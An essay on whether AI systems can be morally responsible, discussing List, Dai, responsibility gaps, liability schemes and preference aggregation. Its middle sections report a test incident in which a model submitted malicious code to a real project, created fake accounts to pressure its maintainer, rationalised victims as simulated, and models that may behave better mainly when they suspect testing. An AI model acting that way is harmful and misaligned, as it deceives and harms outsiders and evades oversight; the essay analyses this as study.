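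In 2021, List revised the conditions by splitting judgmental capacity into moral agency and knowledge, and he made moral agency more demanding. A moral agent must be able to judge its choices right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgments. The knowledge condition requires the agent to have the information it needs or reasonable access to that information. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug. We wouldn't blame her if somebody had swapped the labels, because she couldn't have known, but we would if she hadn't read the label, because she could easily have found out.

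List warns against calling something responsible just because nobody else is. If a hurricane flattens a town and no person is at fault, the hurricane isn't to blame either. He thinks whether a particular AI system meets the conditions for responsibility is an empirical question, and he sees no reason why electronic hardware should prevent it. Keshet's objection to sampling and the argument from origin would both exclude language models, but neither was decisive.

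### Answering to reasons

List connects moral agency with being conversable, in Pettit's sense of being able to take and give reasons. A company can do both. If campaigners object that one of its suppliers employs children, its ethics committee can look into the complaint and either explain why it is mistaken or find another supplier. We can train a dog with biscuits, but we can't persuade it that chasing sheep is unfair to the farmer.

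A company may be able to do this only because its members can, and an AI system has no members. List replies that different mechanisms can make an agent conversable. A company is conversable if it answers and adjusts as a whole, however its staff bring that about.

Language models are so fluent that we may take them to be conversable when they aren't. A model that withdraws a correct answer because the user typed "are you sure?" is giving in to pressure, not responding to a reason. Suppose an LLM agent sorting job applications rejects a woman because of a two-year gap in her career, and she writes that she was caring for her dying father. If the agent is conversable, her explanation should affect what it does as well as what it writes. It should reconsider her application and treat similar gaps differently from then on, but it shouldn't give way to an applicant who merely insists.

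### What tests of moral judgment measure

The tests Dai criticised date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly compared a model's answers with people's. One used questions from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, with readers' verdicts as the standard. Another used short first-person statements, such as reasons why the speaker deserves community service instead of jail. In a third, the model had to suppose that its mother was terminally ill.

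A high score on such a test means the model can predict what certain people would say about a written case. People need that ability, or something like it, to behave decently toward others. But a con artist may predict moral verdicts better than most of us, so a high score is weak evidence that the model would act on them.

Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, asked Americans to rate moral advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The ratings measure readers' impressions of the advice, so good writing may account for some of the result.

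Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared several models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. The models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting. Most of them also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, a bias people did not show. If such a model says no when you ask whether you should report a colleague's fraud, and no again when you ask in a new conversation whether you should keep quiet about it, it has given you opposite advice about the same case. The researchers traced these biases to the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot.

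Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and newer models may be more consistent. But if a model's answer depends on whether the question uses "report" or "keep quiet", it is hardly a judgment about the fraud, even if the model defends it well.

### A perfectly ethical simulator

Dai thinks these tests show that, on the mechanistic view, the ideal system would simulate a perfectly ethical person. On that view, as she presents it, a moral mistake is a gap in knowledge, which developers can fill with more data. But no perfectly ethical person exists, and people who disagree about ethics would disagree about what to simulate.

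This is a fair criticism of treating the majority's verdict as correct and all dissent as noise, but List and Pettit's conditions don't imply that view. They require an agent to be able to make moral judgments, and an agent can do that while recognising that two options are both defensible, or that it doesn't know which is better. A hospital's ethics committee, for example, can meet the conditions without trying to imitate a flawless human being.

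The conditions also do not require perfection. In List's example, a self-driving car must either hit a child or swerve, which would damage a parked car's mirror or slightly injure its own passengers. The car needs to recognise that the child matters more, which it can do without having a view on other moral questions, such as euthanasia. List describes two ways to give it that ability. Engineers can program moral rules into the car, which makes its behaviour easier to check in advance, but nobody has written rules that cover every situation. They can instead train it on thousands of examples, which may capture more of our moral judgment but is harder to check. Both methods belong to the mechanistic view, and the choice between them is a matter of degree and evidence.

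Dai's inference depends on linking the mechanistic view with Plato's claim that virtue is knowledge. That link was already weak, and List's revised condition breaks it, because an agent that knew what was right and ignored it would have the necessary knowledge and still fail to meet the condition.

### Does a text generator control only its text?

Dai grants that a language model might have some judgmental capacity, but doubts that it has relevant control. A model can write that action A is better than action B without doing either. If we consider only the text, the model does have control, but then it could be responsible only for individual pieces of text, not for harms that emerge across many of them.

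When Dai wrote this in 2024, most people used language models as chatbots. Even then, Dai understated what text can do. Someone who writes a cruel letter is responsible for its cruelty, although she controls only the words. For LLM agents, there is now little difference between writing and acting, since a line of text can buy a train ticket or delete a database.

Her point about patterns still holds. Suppose a model advises women to ask for slightly lower salaries than equally qualified men. Each answer might be reasonable advice on its own. The wrong becomes apparent only when someone compares thousands of conversations, which the model can't do from within any one of them. The company that runs the model can make that comparison and change the model. An employee at a discriminatory bank may be in a similar position, since she controls her own decisions but not the pattern they form with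 everyone else's.

So Dai's argument about control supports a narrower conclusion than she drew. An LLM agent that meets the other conditions for responsibility may have enough control to be responsible for a particular act, but not for the effects of millions of copies.

### An attack during a test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks, using a standard exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit such behaviour were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, though no real-world harm resulted. The Institute's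 *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

The choice was significant because the model could have reported that it had failed, but instead it tried to deceive a stranger and compromise their work.

It is less clear whether the agent knew what it was doing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the Institute was not yet sure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to believe they were, it was like the nurse with the swapped labels.

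Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated this for the Institute by replaying the scenario offline. During long tasks, a program periodically replaces the model's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed its misleading references to personas, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue the task and, separately, asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

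With about four additions, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. Yet when it continued the task, it went on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. So it had the relevant information in the replays. In the original incident, it had reasonable access to that information and poor grounds for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated the maintainer's use of AI programming tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use them.

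Criminal courts sometimes tested a defendant's claim of an irresistible impulse by asking whether he would have acted the same way with a policeman at his elbow. The researchers tested the model's control in a similar way by adding a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is alarming, but it held back in the other 22, which suggests it usually had the control it needed.

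The exercise did put the model under pressure. Cyber Daily reports that the Institute set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. We might likewise blame an employee less for forging a customer's signature if she was under pressure to meet an impossible sales target, but she could still have refused.

### Weakness of will, or no judgment?

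The remaining condition is moral agency, where the gap between the model's answers and its conduct matters most. People also act against their own judgment. Aristotle called this *akrasia*, usually translated as "weakness of will". Socrates argued in the *Protagoras* that it never happens, because nobody who really knows what is best does something else. A smoker who lights up while thinking she shouldn't seems to be a counterexample, and we don't conclude from her smoking that she has no views about it.

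To be weak-willed in this sense, an agent must hold the judgment at the time of acting. The replays don't establish that Mythos 5 did. One continuation of the task answered the question and another carried out the attack. They shared the same earlier context, but neither had access to the other. Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which models attacked.

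People also judge a situation one way when someone describes it to them and behave differently in the middle of a task. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment on obedience, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. Beforehand, Milgram described the procedure to a group of students, who predicted on average that about 1 per cent of people would continue to the strongest shock. Of the 40 volunteers, 26 did. Many of the volunteers sweated, trembled and protested as they went on, so they evidently felt that something was wrong. Most of the attacking runs, however, had no comparable sign of conflict.

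Self-deception may be a closer match than weakness of will. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than the other models compared, including less capable ones, so lack of ability can't explain them. As the task went on, it also said more often that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

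One of the bad arguments was that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking an innocent stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be an innocent stranger. The moral premise is correct, but the model used it to reach a convenient belief about the facts when it should have concluded that the attack wasn't part of the exercise. An embezzler does the same when he tells himself he is only borrowing the money, an excuse he needs only because he knows stealing is wrong. Richard Holton describes a similar process in ordinary temptation, where people's judgments shift towards whatever they are tempted to do. We generally blame people for deceiving themselves like this.

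A sceptic can reply that the model had no judgment to act against. On this view, training on questions taught it to give the approved answer when asked about harm, and training on long tasks taught it to finish them, but nothing connected the two. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest something like this when they say that the model's alignment training may have generalised less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, the model's answer about whether the attack was wrong did not reflect anything that guided it during the attack.

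The difference between the two kinds of addition is the best evidence for the sceptic. Sixteen facts that made the attack wrong did not stop it once, but an explicit prohibition stopped it 22 times out of 25. In that setting, the model responded to an order but not to the moral reasons that would have justified it. A soldier who spares prisoners only when an officer tells him to controls his rifle, but we wouldn't say he was acting on a judgment about the prisoners.

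The Institute also tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it wrote down when it didn't try.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
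| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect record, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to fail. It deserves no more moral credit for that than a burglar who passes a house because it has a good lock. Opus 5.5 is a better candidate for moral agency, if its stated reasons were its real ones. The figures for GPT-6 Astra are hard to interpret because it wrote in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

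Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how a user asked Mythos Preview, an earlier model, to delete some files but forgot to provide the tool. The model emptied the files instead. As it did so, researchers detected activity in an internal representation they had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". This looks more like weakness of will, since the sign of a judgment appeared during the act. But such a representation might also become active when a model reads a novel about guilt, so its activity doesn't prove that the model was judging itself.

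Under List's revised conditions, Mythos 5 therefore seems to have fallen short of moral agency in the July test. It could make correct moral judgments when asked, and those judgments may have influenced its excuses, but they didn't control what it did. The failure may not be permanent or shared by all models. Moral agency may also vary with the situation, as it does in a person who is scrupulous at home but not at work.

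### Must a responsible agent feel anything?

Some philosophers would reject the possibility however a model behaved. In *Moral zombies*, Carissa Véliz (2021) argues that moral agency requires sentience, the ability to feel things such as pleasure and pain. She thinks that algorithms are, in their moral behaviour, like philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. She argues that understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing what pain feels like. In her view, an algorithm's "values" can only be items on a list with a number beside each, and a being that can't value anything can't act for moral reasons.

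Mythos 5 fits her description fairly well. It could state that a real person would suffer, but this did not affect what it did. The same could be true of a contract killer, though, who knows what pain feels like. Sentience is therefore not enough to give an agent moral concern, and the question is whether it is necessary.

Many wrongs don't depend on pain. If I promise a dying friend that I will look after her letters, then burn them the next day, nobody will ever feel anything as a result, but I have still wronged her. A being without feelings might understand that. Another reply draws on List, who holds that some companies are fit to be held responsible, although no company has ever felt anything. Véliz can answer that the people in a company feel things on its behalf. Her argument would then count against AI systems but not companies, though she would have to accept that a company's moral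 agency depends on what its members are like as well as on how it is organised.

Kenneth Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, argues that a moral agent must be conscious, meaning that it has inner experience of any kind. On what he regards as the standard account, a moral agent freely chooses its actions and knows right from wrong, and he argues that both abilities presuppose consciousness. If he is right, we can't know whether artificial moral agents are possible until we know whether machines can be conscious.

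In 1987, a Canadian man called Kenneth Parks drove to his parents-in-law's house and killed his mother-in-law, apparently while asleep, and a jury acquitted him. The acquittal fits both Himma's claim that responsibility requires consciousness and List's conditions, which don't mention consciousness. Besides losing experience, a sleepwalker can't take in what someone shouts at him, compare what he is doing with his values, or stop, and those losses would excuse him under List's conditions. To test Himma's claim, we would need someone who could do all three without having any experience, and we know of no such person.

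Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders (2004) argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that a limited kind of moral agency needs no inner life. They count an agent as a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil, interacts with its environment, acts without direct prompting and can change its own rules of behaviour. They separate accountability, being the source of a moral action, from responsibility, which requires the right intentions and mental states. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a lost child, for example, is the source of something good, though we wouldn't credit it with moral reasoning.

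An LLM agent can easily be accountable in this sense, and the idea is useful when investigators need to find out which system did what. But being the source of harm isn't enough to make an agent blameworthy, as the example of the toddler who broke the fence shows. List goes further than Floridi and Sanders, because he thinks a system without consciousness could meet the conditions for full responsibility if it could make moral judgments and act on them.

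Toni Erskine, who studies the ethics of international relations, has long argued that states can be moral agents, so she can't require an agent to have feelings. In *AI and the future of IR* (2024), she instead requires "reflexive autonomy", roughly the ability to reflect on one's own goals and actions and revise them accordingly. A government can do this, for example by reconsidering whether a war is worth fighting. Erskine thinks that existing AI systems can't, however well they pursue their goals.

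Her requirement is close to Taylor's strong evaluation. Its advantage over sentience and consciousness is that we can look for it in what a system does. In one of the Institute's replays, Opus 5 stopped to consider the risk of harming real people and listed the evidence for and against its belief that the attack was part of the exercise. It then investigated further, decided that the maintainer was simulated, and went ahead. It had reflected, though badly, on whether its means were acceptable, but did not consider whether finishing the exercise was worth the risk.

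Erskine needs to require only the capacity to reconsider one's goals, which most adults have. Her standard is therefore not too high just because people rarely reconsider their goals and we blame them anyway. A stronger objection is that this capacity comes in degrees. Courts hold a fourteen-year-old partly responsible for a theft without supposing that he has thought deeply about property. Similarly, an LLM agent that regularly gave up a task because it judged the task wrong, rather than because someone had forbidden it, would have a claim to some responsibility even if it never questioned its goals as a whole.

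### Can anyone punish a model?

Dai has another objection, which would apply even to a model that met all these conditions. She says that holding someone responsible means doing something to shape their future behaviour, such as imposing a penalty. The only way to do this to a model is to improve it, which requires knowing how it ought to behave, and that was the original problem. And if an already optimal model caused harm, there would be nothing left to improve. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007, in a passage that List quotes. He concluded that because we can't punish the machine, we can't hold it responsible.

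Someone can deserve blame even if no one can punish them. A murderer who dies before anyone discovers the crime was still responsible for it. Dai's demand for an account of ideal behaviour is also too strong, because judges can sentence burglars without knowing what a perfect life would be, as long as they know that burglary is wrong. A surgeon who does everything right may still lose a patient, and we don't blame her. Similarly, if an optimal model causes harm without doing anything wrong, there is nothing to punish.

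Whether retraining could count as a sanction depends on what sanctions are for. If the purpose is only to prevent more harm, retraining works well, and so would deletion. Floridi and Sanders propose modifying, disconnecting or deleting harmful artificial agents, but people also modify or disconnect faulty lifts without holding them responsible. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson distinguished resenting someone, which treats them as a participant in a relationship, from taking an "objective attitude", which treats them as something to manage or cure. Developers who adjust a model's weights until the bad behaviour disappears are taking the objective attitude. Similarly, if a prison gave a violent man a drug that removed his aggression while he slept, he might never hurt anyone again, but he wouldn't have answered for what he did.

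Deterrence requires more of the system, which has to foresee the penalty and change its behaviour to avoid it. Suppose an LLM agent gets 1 point for finishing a task and 0 for admitting failure, and loses 5 points if investigators catch it cheating. If they catch 30 per cent of cheats, cheating is worth 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5 points on average, so the agent does better to admit failure. The penalty could deter any agent that pursues points, whether or not the agent deserves it. But if the agent can tell when nobody is checking, it can cheat then and keep the full point.

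Something like this may already be happening. Anthropic's later models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 wrote down that suspicion in only 2 per cent of its runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the training.

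It is also unclear whom the sanction would reach. The run that attacked the software project ended in July. Retraining the weights would change other conversations that had nothing to do with the attack, and releasing Mythos 5.1 leaves Mythos 5 as it was. If each run is a separate agent, retraining is like punishing Betty for what Anna did. A fine would make more sense for a long-lived LLM agent with its own budget and memory, because it could lose money it needed for its projects and remember why. Himma would object that the agent still couldn't suffer, and that punishment has to be unpleasant for whoever receives it. Courts do fine companies, though, even if it is the owners who feel the loss.

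Retraining would come closer to holding a model responsible if it worked through the model's own judgment. Developers could show an LLM agent a record of its actions, let it dispute the charge, and ask it to explain what was wrong and how it would put things right. If it accepted the criticism, they could add its answer to its memory or use it in the next round of training. In the replays, Mythos 5 and the other models seemed far from this. When they stopped attacking, they typically did not undo what they had already done to the maintainer's project.

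## If the machine cannot answer for a harm, who does?

When an ordinary machine causes harm, we can usually find a person who is responsible. If you use a candle properly and still burn down your house, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias uses this example to show that responsibility follows control. You are in control of a product because you know what it will do, either from a manual or, in the case of candles, from common knowledge.

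A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office building to reduce waiting times. It leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and nobody in the building told it to ignore the 34th floor. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such machines to be responsible for everything they do. He argued that society must either stop using them, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

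Unlike the lift, a language model normally keeps the same weights while people use it. But its developers can't predict what it will do with every task, tool and file of notes, which creates much the same problem. List replies that unpredictability alone doesn't excuse anyone. We blame someone for lighting fireworks in a crowd even though they can't predict where the fireworks will land. Matthias partly accepts this, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning. Responsibility is harder to assign when everybody was reasonably careful.

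### The ferry and the hacker

List takes a more exact definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A responsibility gap exists when:

1. a "merely minimal" agent, which can act but can't bear responsibility, does something;
2. nobody else is fully responsible for it; and
3. a normal human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

The model for this is the case of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a passenger ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and sank, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the law held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match what had happened. List thinks we can close such a gap in responsibility by holding the company itself responsible and penalising it through its assets or its permission to operate. This works only if the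 company is more than a minimal agent.

The people around a company or an AI system can also be responsible for what it does, but List thinks this depends on the part they played.

| Role | In a company | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Enacting | A manager who knowingly carries out a decision | A person who knowingly operates the system |
| Authorising | A director, owner or regulator | An owner, provider or regulator |
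| Designing | A founder or policy maker | A developer, manufacturer or policy maker |

In the UK AI Security Institute's test of July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts and put pressure on a stranger without being told to. The Institute authorised the test and Anthropic designed the model, so if either was careless, it bears some responsibility. But a human hacker who did the same would be guilty of deliberate deception, which is worse than carelessness. So if the model was only a minimal agent, Himmelreich's definition implies a responsibility gap, even though there are people to criticise.

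### A licence to operate

To prevent such gaps, List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings such as medicine, finance and war only if the system is itself fit to be held responsible or a legal representative takes on full responsibility for it. Without such a rule, a bank could let a program make its riskiest decisions and blame the algorithm when they went wrong. Whoever is responsible may also need money or insurance to pay for any damage.

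List also discusses an "ethical black box", which would record a system's sensor readings and internal states for investigators, as a flight recorder does. For systems that can't become moral agents, he suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for any harm even if they did nothing wrong. Some food producers already work under such rules.

Michael Da Silva, in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects to both of List's conditions. A diagnostic program might make far fewer mistakes than doctors without being able to make a moral judgment. Banning it for that reason would be perverse when regulators can check its performance and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous. This objection doesn't depend on Da Silva's remark that AI able to reason is "largely conceptual", which is out of date.

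Da Silva objects that strict liability is unfair. Suppose doctors would misdiagnose 5 per cent of 100,000 patients, and a program misdiagnoses 3 per cent. The program prevents 2,000 mistakes but still makes 3,000. If each costs £20,000 in compensation, the developer owes £60 million, even though the program made patients safer and even if the developer took every reasonable precaution. Da Silva suggests a no-fault insurance scheme for medical AI instead. A contribution of £600 per patient would pay for all 3,000 claims, and nobody would be liable for a harm that wasn't their fault.

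The two schemes may differ less than they seem to, because a liable developer could pass on the cost of compensation by charging £600 more per patient. Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to improve, since reducing the error rate from 3 to 2 per cent would save it £20 million. An insurance fund would do the same only if it charged safer developers less. A developer can also pay compensation without accepting blame. The unfairness Da Silva describes is serious if strict liability expresses a moral judgment, but much less so if it is a rule about who pays.

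Da Silva also asks who the responsible representative should be. A company's directors are part of the company and agreed to answer for it, but nobody is part of an AI system in that way. His most plausible candidate is the company that makes the system, in which case ordinary company law applies and AI needs no special rule. List could accept this as long as somebody can pay for the harm.

### A gap in control

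In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue that responsibility gaps don't exist. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, but no human being can be blamed. If blame is fitting, they say, there is a reason to blame someone. There can't be a reason to do something impossible, so it must be possible to blame someone, which makes the definition self-contradictory.

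This doesn't refute Himmelreich, because his definition says only that a person *would* have been responsible had they done the same thing. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a person is the wrong comparison, because a minimal agent is more like a young child. If an adult released a parked car's handbrake for fun and the car broke a fence, the adult would be to blame, but when a toddler does it, we don't think that any blame is missing.

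They suggest that philosophers find gaps because they overlook two possibilities. Sometimes a harm is only an accident and nobody is to blame, and sometimes somebody is to blame indirectly. A drunk driver who can't brake in time is still to blame, because he could have decided not to drive. The person indirectly to blame may also be far from the scene. If a machine injures a factory worker because a safety officer never installed a guard, the operators may have an excuse, but the safety officer doesn't. Anyone who uses an AI system to escape blame is also indirectly to blame for the harm it causes, because setting it up for that purpose is itself blameworthy.

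Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the real danger is a "control gap". An agent has one if its control over its actions falls short of the moral control it ought to have, or ought to imitate if it isn't a moral agent. Mythos 5 is a clear example because it could carry out an attack but didn't respond to the moral reasons against it.

A control gap exists before anything goes wrong, so people can have a duty to close it in advance. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to do so: turning the system into a moral agent, keeping people in meaningful control, safety engineering, and social control, which includes regulating where a system may operate. For example, a drone that can't reliably avoid people might be acceptable over the sea but not over a city.

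The idea of a control gap seems a better guide for developers than that of a responsibility gap, because it doesn't require them to work out how much blame a hypothetical person would deserve. But a control gap is by definition a morally unacceptable risk, so we still need to decide how much risk is acceptable. And closing every such gap wouldn't prevent all accidents, so the law would still have to determine who pays for them.

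### Agents in law

Lawyers use the word "agent" in another sense. A legal agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and can make binding commitments for the principal. A shop's buyer, for example, can commit the shop to paying for a hundred coats.

Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland argues that LLM agents aren't legal agents, in an article presented by Legal Theory Blog (*McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, 2026). After examining the law of the United Kingdom, Australia and the United States, McCullagh concludes that "AI agent" is only a technological label. AI systems have no legal personality, so they can't agree to act for anyone, own property or be liable. If an LLM agent orders the coats by mistake, any legal responsibility must fall on people or companies.

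Victims may have nobody to sue if a criminal has hijacked the system. Suppose someone tricks a shop's LLM agent into emptying a customer's account, and the police never find the thief. McCullagh says the developer or the shop would ordinarily be liable only if its own conduct, such as poor security, had contributed to the risk. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further by treating software as a product and security weaknesses as possible defects. McCullagh thinks strict liability or compulsory insurance is worth considering for the remaining cases.

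Arbel and colleagues think making people liable won't be enough, even when we can find them. If a Walmart employee murders someone, American law can hold the employee liable as well as Walmart. That is sensible because the employee knows what he is planning and can easily stop, while his managers can't watch everyone all the time. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law will need a similar way to influence AI agents directly, whether or not those agents are conscious.

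They propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and nothing would legally count as its action without it. The AI managing the A-corp could authorise other AIs to act within limits, such as spending up to £500 on cloud storage.

The certificate would solve the problem that Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity, tracing an AI's action to a human being. In their story of the household whose internet connection ran through a defence contractor's network, the FBI could have looked up whose A-corp approved the route. "Thick" identity is harder, because it requires finding a lasting agent that has coherent goals and would respond to a penalty. They expect A-corps to develop into such agents, because an AI manager that shared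 control with AIs with different goals would soon lose the money and computing power it needed. The A-corps that survived would therefore tend to be those that pursued consistent goals.

A penalty can influence an A-corp only if the A-corp has enough to lose. Suppose that a safety check costs £50,000 and removes a 10 per cent chance of causing £800,000 of damage. An A-corp with £1 million should pay for the check, because skipping it would cost £80,000 on average. But an A-corp with only £100,000 can't lose more than that, so skipping the check would cost it £10,000 on average. It does better to take the risk. List's requirement of assets or insurance would help, as would making owners pay when they could reasonably have prevented the harm, which Arbel and colleagues allow for.

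In 2017, a European Parliament report recommended exploring whether the most sophisticated robots could be given legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has called for banning companies run by algorithms, arguing that they would be useful mostly for crime. Neither position depends on whether machines are moral agents, because the law can treat something as a person even if it has no conscience, as it does with a company that exists only to own one flat.

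### A good therapist or a good person?

Dai suggests that we judge an AI system by how well it does a particular job, and avoid the question of its moral character altogether. We treat doctors in a similar way. A doctor who commits malpractice may be a bad person, but we hold her accountable by asking whether she met the standards of her profession.

She cites a study that compared language models with human therapists. The researchers had known standards for good therapy, so they could assess a model as a therapist without having to decide whether it made a good person. In another study on maternal health, practitioners and patients tried a chatbot and then proposed ethical guidelines for such systems.

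Judging by use also works well for the July test. Companies hire human security testers to break into their systems, and a tester who attacks someone outside the agreed exercise has done the job badly, however skilful the attack. We can say the same about Mythos 5 without deciding whether it was weak-willed or lacked moral judgment.

The method is less helpful for a general-purpose assistant, because no profession has standards for everything the assistant does. The same model may help one person with a tax return and another with a letter to an estranged brother. Even where standards exist, people had to agree on them. Therapists once disagreed about whether homosexuality was an illness, and a model that met the professional standards of 1960 would have tried to cure it. Dai recognises that the more open-ended a system's use, the more it matters who decides how it should behave.

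### Who decides?

Dai therefore treats a model's values as the outcome of a political process, which people can accept even if they dislike the result. Someone who votes for the losing party may still accept the new government because she accepted the election.

Dai doubts that the usual way of training models has this kind of authority. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and turn the results into something like a general rule. But I may want something for myself without wanting it as a general rule. For example, I may enjoy hearing that my business plan is brilliant and still not want a chatbot to tell everyone that their plans are brilliant.

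Jean-Jacques Rousseau drew a similar distinction in *The Social Contract* (1762). The "will of all" is the sum of what people want for themselves, while the "general will" is what they want as members of a community, for the common good. Every driver in a town might like to be exempt from the speed limit outside the school, but if asked what limit should apply to everyone, they might all choose 20 miles an hour. Dai emphasises that people must take part in forming the general will and then commit themselves to it, so collecting their preferences as data isn't enough.

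Rousseau was thinking of citizens of a single state. The users of a language model live in many countries and may have little in common besides the product, so it isn't obvious that they have a general will. The model also affects people who don't use it, such as the software maintainer in the July test.

A fair process can also produce bad decisions. Tossing a coin to decide whether a defendant is guilty would treat both sides equally, but no one would accept it as a trial. The philosopher David Estlund holds that democratic decisions are legitimate, even when they are wrong, partly because the procedure behind them tends to produce good decisions. A jury's verdict has authority even if it is mistaken, because juries that hear and discuss the evidence usually decide better than a coin toss would.

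Estlund doesn't think we should simply obey experts, because people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. By his standard, a company that asks the public about its model's values must use a procedure that people have reason to accept and that is likely to get things right. The procedure's accuracy may be hard to check when people disagree about the right answer, but some methods of combining opinions are clearly worse than others.

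### Fifty-one people and a bad poem

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a bad poem, and the developer asks 100 people to rank three replies. Reply A criticises the poem frankly, reply B praises it and suggests one improvement, and reply C only praises it. Fifty-one people rank A first, B second and C third, while the other 49 rank B first, C second and A third. In a Borda count, a voting method, a reply gets two points for each first place and one for each second place.

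| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 people: A, B, C | 102 | 51 | 0 |
| 49 people: B, C, A | 0 | 98 | 49 |
| Total | 102 | 149 | 49 |

B wins easily, although a majority prefers A to B. That isn't necessarily a bad result, because nearly half the people think A is the worst reply and nobody thinks that of B. But it differs from the result under majority rule, and a developer ought to know which method it is using.

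In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the standard way of learning from pooled comparisons ranks answers by how often they win on average, as a Borda count does. The method gives each answer a score and converts any two scores into probabilities with the formula that a language model uses for tokens, at a temperature of 1. Training fits the scores to people's choices as closely as possible, in effect raising an answer's score if it wins more comparisons than the formula predicts and lowering it if it wins fewer. For example, if reply A wins 51 per cent of its comparisons with B and 51 per cent with C, it averages 51 per cent. If B wins 49 per cent against A and all of its comparisons with C, it averages 74.5 per cent. The best-fitting scores are then about 0 for A, 0.71 for B and −0.80 for C. These scores predict that 67 per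 cent of people prefer B to A, although only 49 per cent do. A chatbot trained to get high scores would learn to give reply B.

The proof assumes unlimited data and that people compare every pair of answers equally often, so real training may only approximate a Borda count. But Borda counts have a weakness that matters in practice, because the result can depend on an option nobody expects to win. If the developer had never included C, A would have beaten B by 51 to 49. Whoever writes the candidate answers therefore has some power over the outcome.

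People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's 51 supporters pretend to prefer C to B, then A gets 102 points, C gets 100 and B gets 98, so A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the people who compare answers for a developer have the same incentive.

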